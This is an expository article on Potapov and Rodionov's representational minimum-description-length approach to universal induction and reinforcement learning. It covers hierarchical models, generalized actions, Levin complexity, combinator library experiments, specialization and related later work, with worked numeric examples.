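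To choose an action, the agent has to predict future inputs, and the segment models alone cannot do that. Suppose a robot has divided its history into four segments (day, night, day, night) and has a model that describes each one in full detail. None of these models contains the information that a day comes next. The agent also needs a model that produces the sequence of segment models and extends it.

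The calculation of how much search is needed requires the models to be nearly independent, but predicting the future requires some dependence between them. Both requirements can be met when the link between segments takes few bits compared with their contents. For example, specifying whether the next segment is a day or a night takes one bit, and describing the scene itself may take thousands.

Potapov and Rodionov build the higher levels in the same way as the first. For a string $\alpha$, the agent finds a model $\mu^{(1)}$ within a representation $S^{(1)}$. It then treats that model as data for the next level, leaving the noise behind:

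$$\mu^{(1)} = \arg\min_{\mu}\left[\,l(\mu) + K_{S^{(1)}}(\alpha \mid \mu)\right]$$

$$\mu^{(i+1)} = \arg\min_{\mu}\left[\,l(\mu) + K_{S^{(i+1)}}(\mu^{(i)} \mid \mu)\right]$$

The subscript on $K$ names the representation that the agent uses. The total for $m$ levels should be the noise at every level plus the model at the top:

$$L(\alpha) = K_{S^{(1)}}(\alpha \mid \mu^{(1)}) + \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} K_{S^{(i+1)}}(\mu^{(i)} \mid \mu^{(i+1)}) + l(\mu^{(m)})$$

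This corrects the version in the 2012 paper, which starts the sum at $i=2$ and uses $S^{(i)}$ inside it. The level-by-level equations require $S^{(i+1)}$, because that is the representation in which $\mu^{(i+1)}$ describes $\mu^{(i)}$. Starting at $i=2$ also omits the term for recovering the first model from the second, so with two levels the sum is empty. The same indices appear in the conference proceedings.

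The missing term can change the answer. For example, a program might read a smudged five-character word whose second character could be the letter l or the digit 1. The first-level model takes 35 bits either way, at seven per character. The ink fits the digit slightly better, leaving 20 bits of noise compared with 22 for the letter. At the second level, a dictionary of 4,096 words encodes "clock" in 12 bits. The program can encode "c1ock" as the entry for "clock" plus a 10-bit correction.

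| Reading | Noise in the ink | Correction | Dictionary entry | Full total | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1ock | 20 | 10 | 12 | 42 | 32 |
| clock | 22 | 0 | 12 | 34 | 34 |

The full total favours "clock" by 8 bits, whereas the printed formula, which omits the correction, favours "c1ock" by 2 bits. The error is only in the indices, and the surrounding equations make the intended meaning clear, but anyone who implements the formula as printed will get wrong results.

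The example also shows why building upwards is greedy. An agent that settles the first level before it considers the second compares 55 bits with 57 and keeps "c1ock". By the time it consults the dictionary, it has discarded the better reading. Searching all levels at once would prevent this mistake but bring back the huge joint search that building upwards is meant to avoid.

As a compromise, Potapov and Rodionov use adaptive resonance theory, Stephen Grossberg's account of how expectations and incoming signals reinforce each other in perception. The agent keeps several candidate models at each level, and models at different levels support or suppress one another until a consistent set remains. The total description length measures the support. If the reader keeps both candidates for the smudged character, the word level can reverse the earlier preference. Potapov had proposed this kind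 of feedback for machine vision in 2007. In the 2012 paper, Potapov and Rodionov do not explain how many candidates to keep and give no guarantee that the process will find the best set, so the method is a heuristic.

A representation built from early experience will fit later data less well, but changing it can break the link between the states it defines and the values the agent has attached to them. Potapov and Rodionov proposed in 2013 to keep the old levels of representation and add new ones above them, with most prediction and planning at the top. Their experiments gave the agent its states in advance, so they tested the learning of values but not of representations.

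### From action chains to generalized actions

It might seem natural to break up the policy program $p$ in the same way as the environment program $q$. Potapov and Rodionov argue that the agent does not need $p$ at all. It has to infer how the environment works, but it can simply choose its own actions. They therefore replace the search over policies with a search over chains of future actions:

$$A^{*} = \arg\max_{A}\; V_{km_k}^{\,q_{opt}(y_{<k}A)}$$

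Here $A$ is a chain of actions from cycle $k$ to the horizon $m_k$. The agent takes the first action of the best chain, $A^{*}$. With four possible actions and ten cycles to plan, there are $4^{10}$ (about a million) chains, whereas policy programs can be any length.

This is safe when the agent has one deterministic model, because the model determines every future input for any chain of actions, so the agent gains nothing by waiting to see what happens. Hutter likewise notes that an agent in a fully known deterministic environment could work out the best behaviour in advance.

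With several models, a fixed chain of actions can be a bad plan. Suppose a reward of 10 lies behind one of two doors, and two equally weighted models place it behind different doors. A sign shows the right door, but reading it reduces the total reward by 1. A fixed chain must specify the door in advance, so its expected reward is at most 5. An agent following a policy can read the sign and then choose the right door, for a certain reward of 9. An agent that replanned a fixed chain every cycle would use the sign if it happened to see it, but would never give up reward to read it, because no fixed chain benefits from the information. Hutter's formula for uncertain environments therefore alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over the inputs that might follow. The 2013 equation sums over models, so it goes back to policies.

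Even with one model, the number of chains of actions grows too fast. With four possible actions, there are about a trillion chains over 20 cycles. Potapov and Rodionov suggest using generalized actions, which are combinations of elementary actions or small programs that produce them. For example, "open the door" might stand for ten arm movements. The environment model would then take generalized actions as its input. People likewise rarely predict the effect of each muscle movement. Generalized actions would also depend on how the agent represents what it senses, because "take the apple" makes sense only to an agent that can pick out an apple.

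Generalized actions help only if they leave fewer chains to search. If two generalized actions can replace ten elementary ones, a repertoire of 20 generalized actions gives 400 chains instead of a million. A repertoire of 2,000 gives 4 million, which is worse than using elementary actions. But a small repertoire may lack the sequence the agent needs.

The RMDL score cannot determine how large the repertoire of actions should be, because it measures how briefly a representation describes data the agent has received, not how quickly a set of actions lets the agent find rewarding plans. Potapov and Rodionov state that a rule for scoring actions would have to include how much computation the search takes, that no such rule exists, and that they can offer representations for actions only as an idea.

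### Which details matter for reward

A similar objection applies to the senses, because the score counts every bit of input alike, whether or not it affects the agent's reward. Suppose a robot records 10,000 camera images of a room with patterned wallpaper, and a small warning light is on in 1% of them, always just before a penalty. Describing the light takes about 808 bits over the whole history, and describing the penalties separately takes about 808 more. A representation that links the two therefore saves at most 808 bits, while one that captures the wallpaper might save a million.

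With unlimited search this would do no harm, because the best representation would include both regularities as long as the code for the link took fewer than 808 bits. But a real agent has to stop searching at some point, and using this score, it looks to the wallpaper first. The hierarchy can make this worse, because if the first level treats the light as noise, the higher levels, where the agent plans, never receive it.

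Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a score that avoids this. Potapov and Rodionov do not cite it, although a shorter version appeared at the AGI conference in 2009. Hutter looks for a map $\Phi$ that reduces each history to a state, and judges the map by

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\Phi) = CL(\text{states} \mid \text{actions}) + CL(\text{rewards} \mid \text{states, actions}) + CL(\Phi)$$

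where $CL$ is a code length in bits. The observations themselves do not appear. They matter only through the states, and a more detailed set of states is worth its cost only if it makes the rewards easier to predict. Hutter notes that small details of an image are irrelevant to someone driving a car but can be decisive for someone buying a painting, who needs to know whether it is the original.

In Hutter's worked example, the observations are fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and the reward is twice the previous observation plus the current one. The candidate maps remember different numbers of recent observations, and the example ignores the cost of the map itself. For 1,000 cycles, the formulas give these lengths:

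| Observations remembered | States (bits) | Rewards (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 |

The score is best for a memory of two observations, which is the correct choice. Remembering only one observation is slightly worse than remembering none, because describing the states takes more bits than it removes from the description of the rewards. If each observation also contained a million random pixels, these totals would stay the same. A description of the full input would grow by a million bits per cycle, although the RMDL score could still treat the pixels as noise.

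Hutter's approach has the opposite weakness. An agent that receives a reward only at the end of a chess game has very little to guide its choice of states, whereas RMDL can compress every board position. States chosen for one set of rewards may also be useless when the rewards change. Hutter was unsure whether his cost function was right, because it includes the code length of the states as well as the rewards and so probably penalizes large sets of states too heavily. He derived an alternative that sums over all possible state sequences and codes only the rewards, but left open whether that was the right criterion. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) later implemented the approach with an extended version of the original cost function, using trees that assign a state to each history.

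Potapov and Rodionov's 2013 agent gives reward a larger role, since it learns which states are valuable. But it still uses description length alone to choose the representation that defines those states, so a detail that matters for reward, such as a warning light, gets no priority over an irrelevant one, such as the wallpaper.

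## How the authors searched for representations in practice

In the conclusion of their 2012 paper, Potapov and Rodionov acknowledge that their score counts bits but not computing time. It therefore reflects the slightly longer description that results from cutting a history into segments, but not the much shorter search.

They suggest rebuilding the score on Levin complexity, which adds running time to program length. Franz (2015), in *Toward Tractable Universal Induction Through Recursive Program Learning*, gives the definition as

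$$Kt(x) = \min_p \left[\, l(p) + \log_2 t \;:\; U(p) = x \text{ in } t \text{ steps} \,\right]$$

Suppose a 20-bit program prints a string in $2^{40}$ steps, and a 45-bit program prints the same string in $2^{10}$ steps. By Kolmogorov complexity, which counts only length, the 20-bit program is better. Levin complexity adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the length, so the 45-bit program is better, with a total of 55 against 60. At a billion steps per second, the short program takes about 18 minutes and the long one about a microsecond, which matters to an agent that runs its model thousands of times while planning.

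The logarithm comes from Leonid Levin's search method, which runs all programs in parallel and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. The search therefore takes roughly $2^{l(p)} \cdot t$ steps to finish a program of length $l(p)$ that runs for $t$ steps. That is $2^{55}$ steps for the long program and $2^{60}$ for the short one, so the search finds the long program 32 times sooner.

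Counting time also makes the quantity computable, because a search can abandon any program once its running time alone exceeds the lowest total found so far. This does not guarantee that the quantity can be computed efficiently. *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (2025) gives an efficient method for predicting every sequence that a randomized program can generate efficiently, but the result depends on an assumption about time-bounded complexity.

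In their later experiments, Potapov and Rodionov worked on the search and scored candidates by length and accuracy, rather than developing the time-sensitive score.

### Choosing the building blocks

Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators*, tested how the choice of basic operations affects a search for short programs. They used combinatory logic, in which a program is an expression made of symbols called combinators, and running it means rewriting the expression by fixed rules. The main ones are:

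| Combinator | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| K | K x y → x | drops the second argument |
| S | S x y z → x z (y z) | uses the third argument twice |
| B | B x y z → x (y z) | groups two arguments |
| W | W x y → x y y | repeats an argument |
| Y | Y x → x (Y x) | repeats forever |

S and K alone can express any computable function. To generate data, Potapov and Rodionov added the symbols 0 and 1, which have no rules, and removed the brackets from the final expression to get a string. For example, S10(01) becomes 1(01)(0(01)), which gives 101001.

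The set of combinators, or library, acts as the reference machine and serves much the same purpose as a representation, because any program can use a piece of code in the library by writing a single symbol. Combinatory logic also suits genetic search, which improves a population of programs by recombining them, because swapping parts between two expressions always gives a valid expression. Such swaps need much more care in languages with variables, which include most programming languages.

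Each run used a population of 2,000 expressions. In every generation, the search produced 4,000 candidates by exchanging random parts of parent expressions, deleting parts and replacing single symbols. It then kept the candidates that best combined short length with accurate output. The population usually settled within about 500 generations.

Even a row of zeros was a real test for the smallest library. With S and K, the search found expressions such as S00(S00(000)), which prints 18 zeros and stops. Expressions that print zeros forever appeared only when the target was much longer, up to 80 zeros, and then in only about 27% of runs. After Potapov and Rodionov added I, C, B and W (I returns its argument unchanged, and C swaps two arguments), every run found SWW(B0) or an equivalent within a few tens of generations. That expression never stops, because three rewriting steps bring back its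 own core:

$$SWW(B0) \to W(B0)(W(B0)) \to B0(W(B0))(W(B0)) \to 0\,\big(W(B0)(W(B0))\big)$$

The last expression is a 0 followed by the expression from the second position, so each cycle adds another 0. Replacing the 0 with 01 gives 010101 and so on, which makes SWW(B_) a general tool for repetition and a good candidate for the library. Y produces the same repetition directly. With S, K and Y in the library, the search found Y(01) in one or two generations.

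A larger library did not always help. One target consisted of a 25-bit block followed by its first 20 bits, so the natural continuation was the block's last five bits, 11010. With S and K, every run reproduced the string, usually with the right continuation. With I, C, B and W added, only about 60% of runs did. Y had made simple repetition trivial, but adding it to S and K for this target filled the population with very short, inaccurate expressions such as Y(S0011).

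Potapov and Rodionov blame the search, because the larger library's solutions were shorter. But they were shorter only in symbols. Without brackets, the S and K solution they print has 17 symbols and the larger library's has 16. Each symbol takes 2 bits when there are four to choose from and 3 bits when there are eight, so the solutions take 34 and 48 bits. By that count, the larger library made this string's description longer as well as harder to find.

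The hardest target was a string whose runs of zeros grew by one each time: 01, 001, 0001 and so on. Fewer than 20% of searches reproduced it, and the expressions they found did not predict well. One expression matched the string up to a run of six zeros, then printed 0001 instead of seven zeros and a 1. Averaging many expressions, as Solomonoff induction does, might have improved the predictions, but Potapov and Rodionov call the outcome "far from ideal."

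Potapov and Rodionov conclude that nobody can choose the best library in advance, because it depends on both the task and the search method. They set all the libraries in these experiments by hand. They suggest moving any expression that recurs in several solutions into the library. They also suggest learning such expressions on easy strings first, because harder strings have many alternative solutions that hide the common part. For example, for 0111 repeated, the search often found expressions containing W011, which produces 0111, instead of 0111 itself. They left automating this process to later work.

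### Searching for a representation and its inverse

Even with a good representation $S$, the agent must still search for a description of each new string. Working vision systems avoid this search by computing a description directly from the image, for instance with a filter that extracts edges. In *Making Universal Induction Efficient by Specialization*, Potapov and Rodionov (2014) ask how a universal learner could obtain such shortcuts for itself. They cite the 2012 paper and use its criterion for choosing representations.

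Specialization turns a general program into a faster one by fixing one of its inputs in advance. A program that raises $x$ to the power $n$ needs a loop, but if $n$ is always 2, it can simply compute $x \times x$. Potapov and Rodionov apply this to the procedure that takes a representation $S$ and a string $x$ and searches for the shortest description of $x$. Fixing $S$ should give a program $S'$ that goes straight from the string to its description, so that

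$$S(S'(x)) = x$$

For a collection of strings, the best $S'$ is the one that minimizes the total length of their descriptions. This defines what an ideal specializer would produce but gives no method for building one. Standard techniques guarantee only a linear speedup, which is far too little to replace an exponential search.

Potapov and Rodionov therefore searched for $S$ and $S'$ together. Suppose $S$ takes 10 bits, $S'$ takes 15, and each of 100 strings has a 30-bit description. A direct search tries $2^{30}$ descriptions for each string and each candidate $S$, or about 110 trillion trials. A paired search tests $2^{25}$ pairs on each string, or about 3.4 billion trials, roughly 33,000 times fewer. The advantage depends on $S'$ being short. If $S'$ took 35 bits, the paired search would need 32 times as many trials as the direct one.

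They tested both methods with genetic search and a library of nine combinators.

| Collection | Direct search | Paired search |
|---|---|---|
| 11100101, ten times | poor solution | solved |
| 16 random strings that begin with 0 | no exact solution | solved |
| Eight-bit strings with identical halves | solved in some runs | solved in some runs |
| Six digits with mirror symmetry, such as 159951 | failed | solved |
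| Six digits, third and fourth equal, such as 307718 | failed | solved |

The first collection shows why the direct search gets stuck. The search settled on 1110 as the representation and 0101 as the description of every string. Extending the representation to 11100 would improve it, but would also make all ten descriptions wrong, and the search would have to correct each one separately. In the paired search, the descriptions come from $S'$, so one change to $S'$ corrects them all.

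For the mirror-symmetric strings, the search found the three-symbol program JKK as $S'$. It reduces 159951 to its last three digits, 951, and the matching $S$ rebuilds the other half. The same $S'$ would turn a new string such as 204402 into 402 without any search.

These regularities are very small, but both methods could still miss them. Potapov and Rodionov report success in 25% of runs for the strings with identical halves, and they give no rates for the other collections. The paired search also failed on many collections that look simple to a person, especially those with strings of different lengths, such as 00, 11, 000, 111 and 0000. Potapov and Rodionov compare the paired search to an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, but with arbitrary programs in place of networks. The paired search is the closest they came to an automatic search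 for representations as the 2012 paper defines them.

### Better search within a given representation

*Optimization Framework with Minimum Description Length Principle for Probabilistic Programming* (Potapov, Batishcheva and Rodionov, 2015) addresses a part of the problem where a person supplies the representation. In probabilistic programming, a programmer writes a program that generates data by making random choices, and the system works out which choices would have produced the observed data. The program corresponds to $S$, and the choices correspond to a description.

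Looking only for the single best set of choices is fast but can go wrong. In one test, the program picked one of three centres, at −7, 2 and 10, and drew a random number near it. The observed number was 4, so the centre at 2 was the obvious answer, but the system returned a nearly random centre. It could set the drawn number to 4 directly, however improbable that was for the chosen centre. The remedy was to add up automatically the information content in bits of every random choice, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. The system then picked the right centre every time.

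The same rule let a short program count red blood cells in microscope images by drawing circles and comparing the result with the image. Potapov, Batishcheva and Rodionov give total description lengths, in bits, for four small image fragments:

| Circles | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,650 | 20,201 | 14,680 | 9,271 |
| 2 | 14,038 | 19,612 | 13,995 | 8,155 |
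| 3 | 13,131 | 18,888 | 12,808 | 8,161 |
| 4 | 12,687 | 17,955 | 12,392 | 8,163 |
| 5 | 12,689 | 17,104 | 12,317 | 8,163 |
| 6 | 12,690 | 17,115 | 12,321 | 8,169 |

The totals are smallest with 4, 5, 5 and 2 circles, and Potapov and colleagues report that the minimums generally match the number of cells. Some of the differences are small. In the first image, a fifth circle adds only 2 bits to the total, because it takes about 10 bits to describe but saves most of them by fitting the parts of a cell that aren't quite round. The method determines the number of objects in a model, which is a useful part of the 2012 scheme, but the programmer has already decided that the image consists of circles.

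At the AGI conference in 2017, Potapov and Rodionov returned to specialization with neural networks. In *Genetic algorithms with DNN-based trainable crossover as an example of partial specialization* (2018), they argue that a program can't always compute a solution directly from the problem, but that training can still make the search better informed. They replaced the random recombination step of a genetic search with a network that takes two candidate solutions and the problem's parameters and proposes a new candidate. For comparison, they had another network produce the answer without any search.

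On systems of five linear equations, the direct network gave poor answers. The search with trained recombination got close in a few generations, much faster than ordinary genetic search, although its final answers were slightly less precise on average. On minimizing simple quadratic functions, it was faster and more precise than ordinary genetic search. On a small classification problem, the direct network did nearly perfectly, so search was unnecessary.

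Potapov and Rodionov also report two weaknesses. Both networks did badly on problems outside the range of their training examples. A network given only one candidate also did about as well as one given two, so the gains came almost entirely from training the network on the problem, not from combining solutions. The experiments involved searching for lists of numbers rather than programs, and the idea has not yet been shown to work on the much harder search for $S$.

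### Later direction and reception

In 2018 Potapov, by then affiliated with SingularityNET as well as ITMO University in St Petersburg, gave a talk in Moscow titled *Universality and efficient inference*. He argued that any approach that ignores efficient universal induction will most likely produce another narrow system (Potapov, 2018). He listed better reference machines, genetic programming and self-improvement as ways to speed up universal induction, but judged them "still not enough." His next step was specialization, followed by partial specialization.

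He planned to extend a probabilistic programming language so that it could control its own inference, and to combine it with OpenCog, a cognitive architecture whose knowledge base can hold arbitrary programs. OpenCog would store and manage specialized models that the system learned for particular domains. This resembles the 2012 idea of an agent with several learned representations, but the slides describe it in terms of generative models and inference, without the RMDL score.

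The score had already played a small part in the group's search experiments. Only one of the group's four papers from 2013 to 2017, the one on specialization, cites the 2012 proposal. Franz, who is outside the group, cites the combinator paper but not the 2012 proposal. He lists the combinator paper among several attempts to induce programs, and takes a more systematic approach to testing them.

Potapov and Rodionov picked their test strings by hand, which makes it hard to tell how general their method is. Franz instead ran every Turing machine with two internal states (about a million) or three (about ten billion) and collected the different sequences they printed. An algorithm built from four simple functions, such as one that repeats a symbol and one that counts upwards, then tried to find a short program for each sequence. Like the combinators, these functions were fixed in advance. The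 algorithm succeeded on all 210 sequences from the two-state machines and on about 80% of a random sample of 200 from the three-state machines. Franz argues that a general learner should master everything simple before moving on to more complex data.

### A library learned from data

In the 2018 talk, Potapov said that deep learning was bad at high-level reasoning and planning, and that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, was not enough to learn algorithms. He was judging the networks of the time. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient descent to train a network called NEO, which infers short programs from pairs of images and learns the operations that make up those programs. NEO does this without being given the programs or names for the operations.

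Each training example is a "before" image and an "after" image. NEO builds a program by choosing an operation from a learned list, applying it, comparing the result with the "after" image and choosing again. An object might move down, change colour and then rotate. If NEO has learned these three operations from other examples, it can explain the combination even though that combination was not in its training data. It can also build programs longer than any used to produce that data. Baek and colleagues test whether a program generalises beyond one pair by applying it to another "before" image that underwent the same change.

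To decide how many steps a program should have, NEO minimizes

$$\lambda^k\, \ell(y, \hat{y}_k)$$

where $\ell(y, \hat{y}_k)$ is the error at position $k$ in the sequence of results and $\lambda$ is a number greater than 1. An extra step is worthwhile only if it divides the error by more than $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1.1$ and errors of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.095 at the first three positions, the products are 0.55, 0.121 and 0.126, so NEO stops at the second. During training, only the result at the chosen position updates the network, which pushes it towards operations that explain many examples in few steps.

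Like the RMDL principle, this aims for one shared set of operations and a short program for each observation. Baek and colleagues cite Peter Grünwald's work for the MDL principle, but their criterion measures only the number of steps in a program and the size of the error. It does not count the bits in the library or in the network that carries out the operations, and the researchers set the maximum number of operations beforehand. The RMDL score would include all of that in $l(S)$.

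Unlike Potapov and Rodionov's combinator search, NEO learns its library, but it gives up universality to do so. Its programs are sequences of operations without loops or branches, so they cannot express every computable regularity. Combinator expressions can express all of them, but the genetic search rarely found the expressions it needed.
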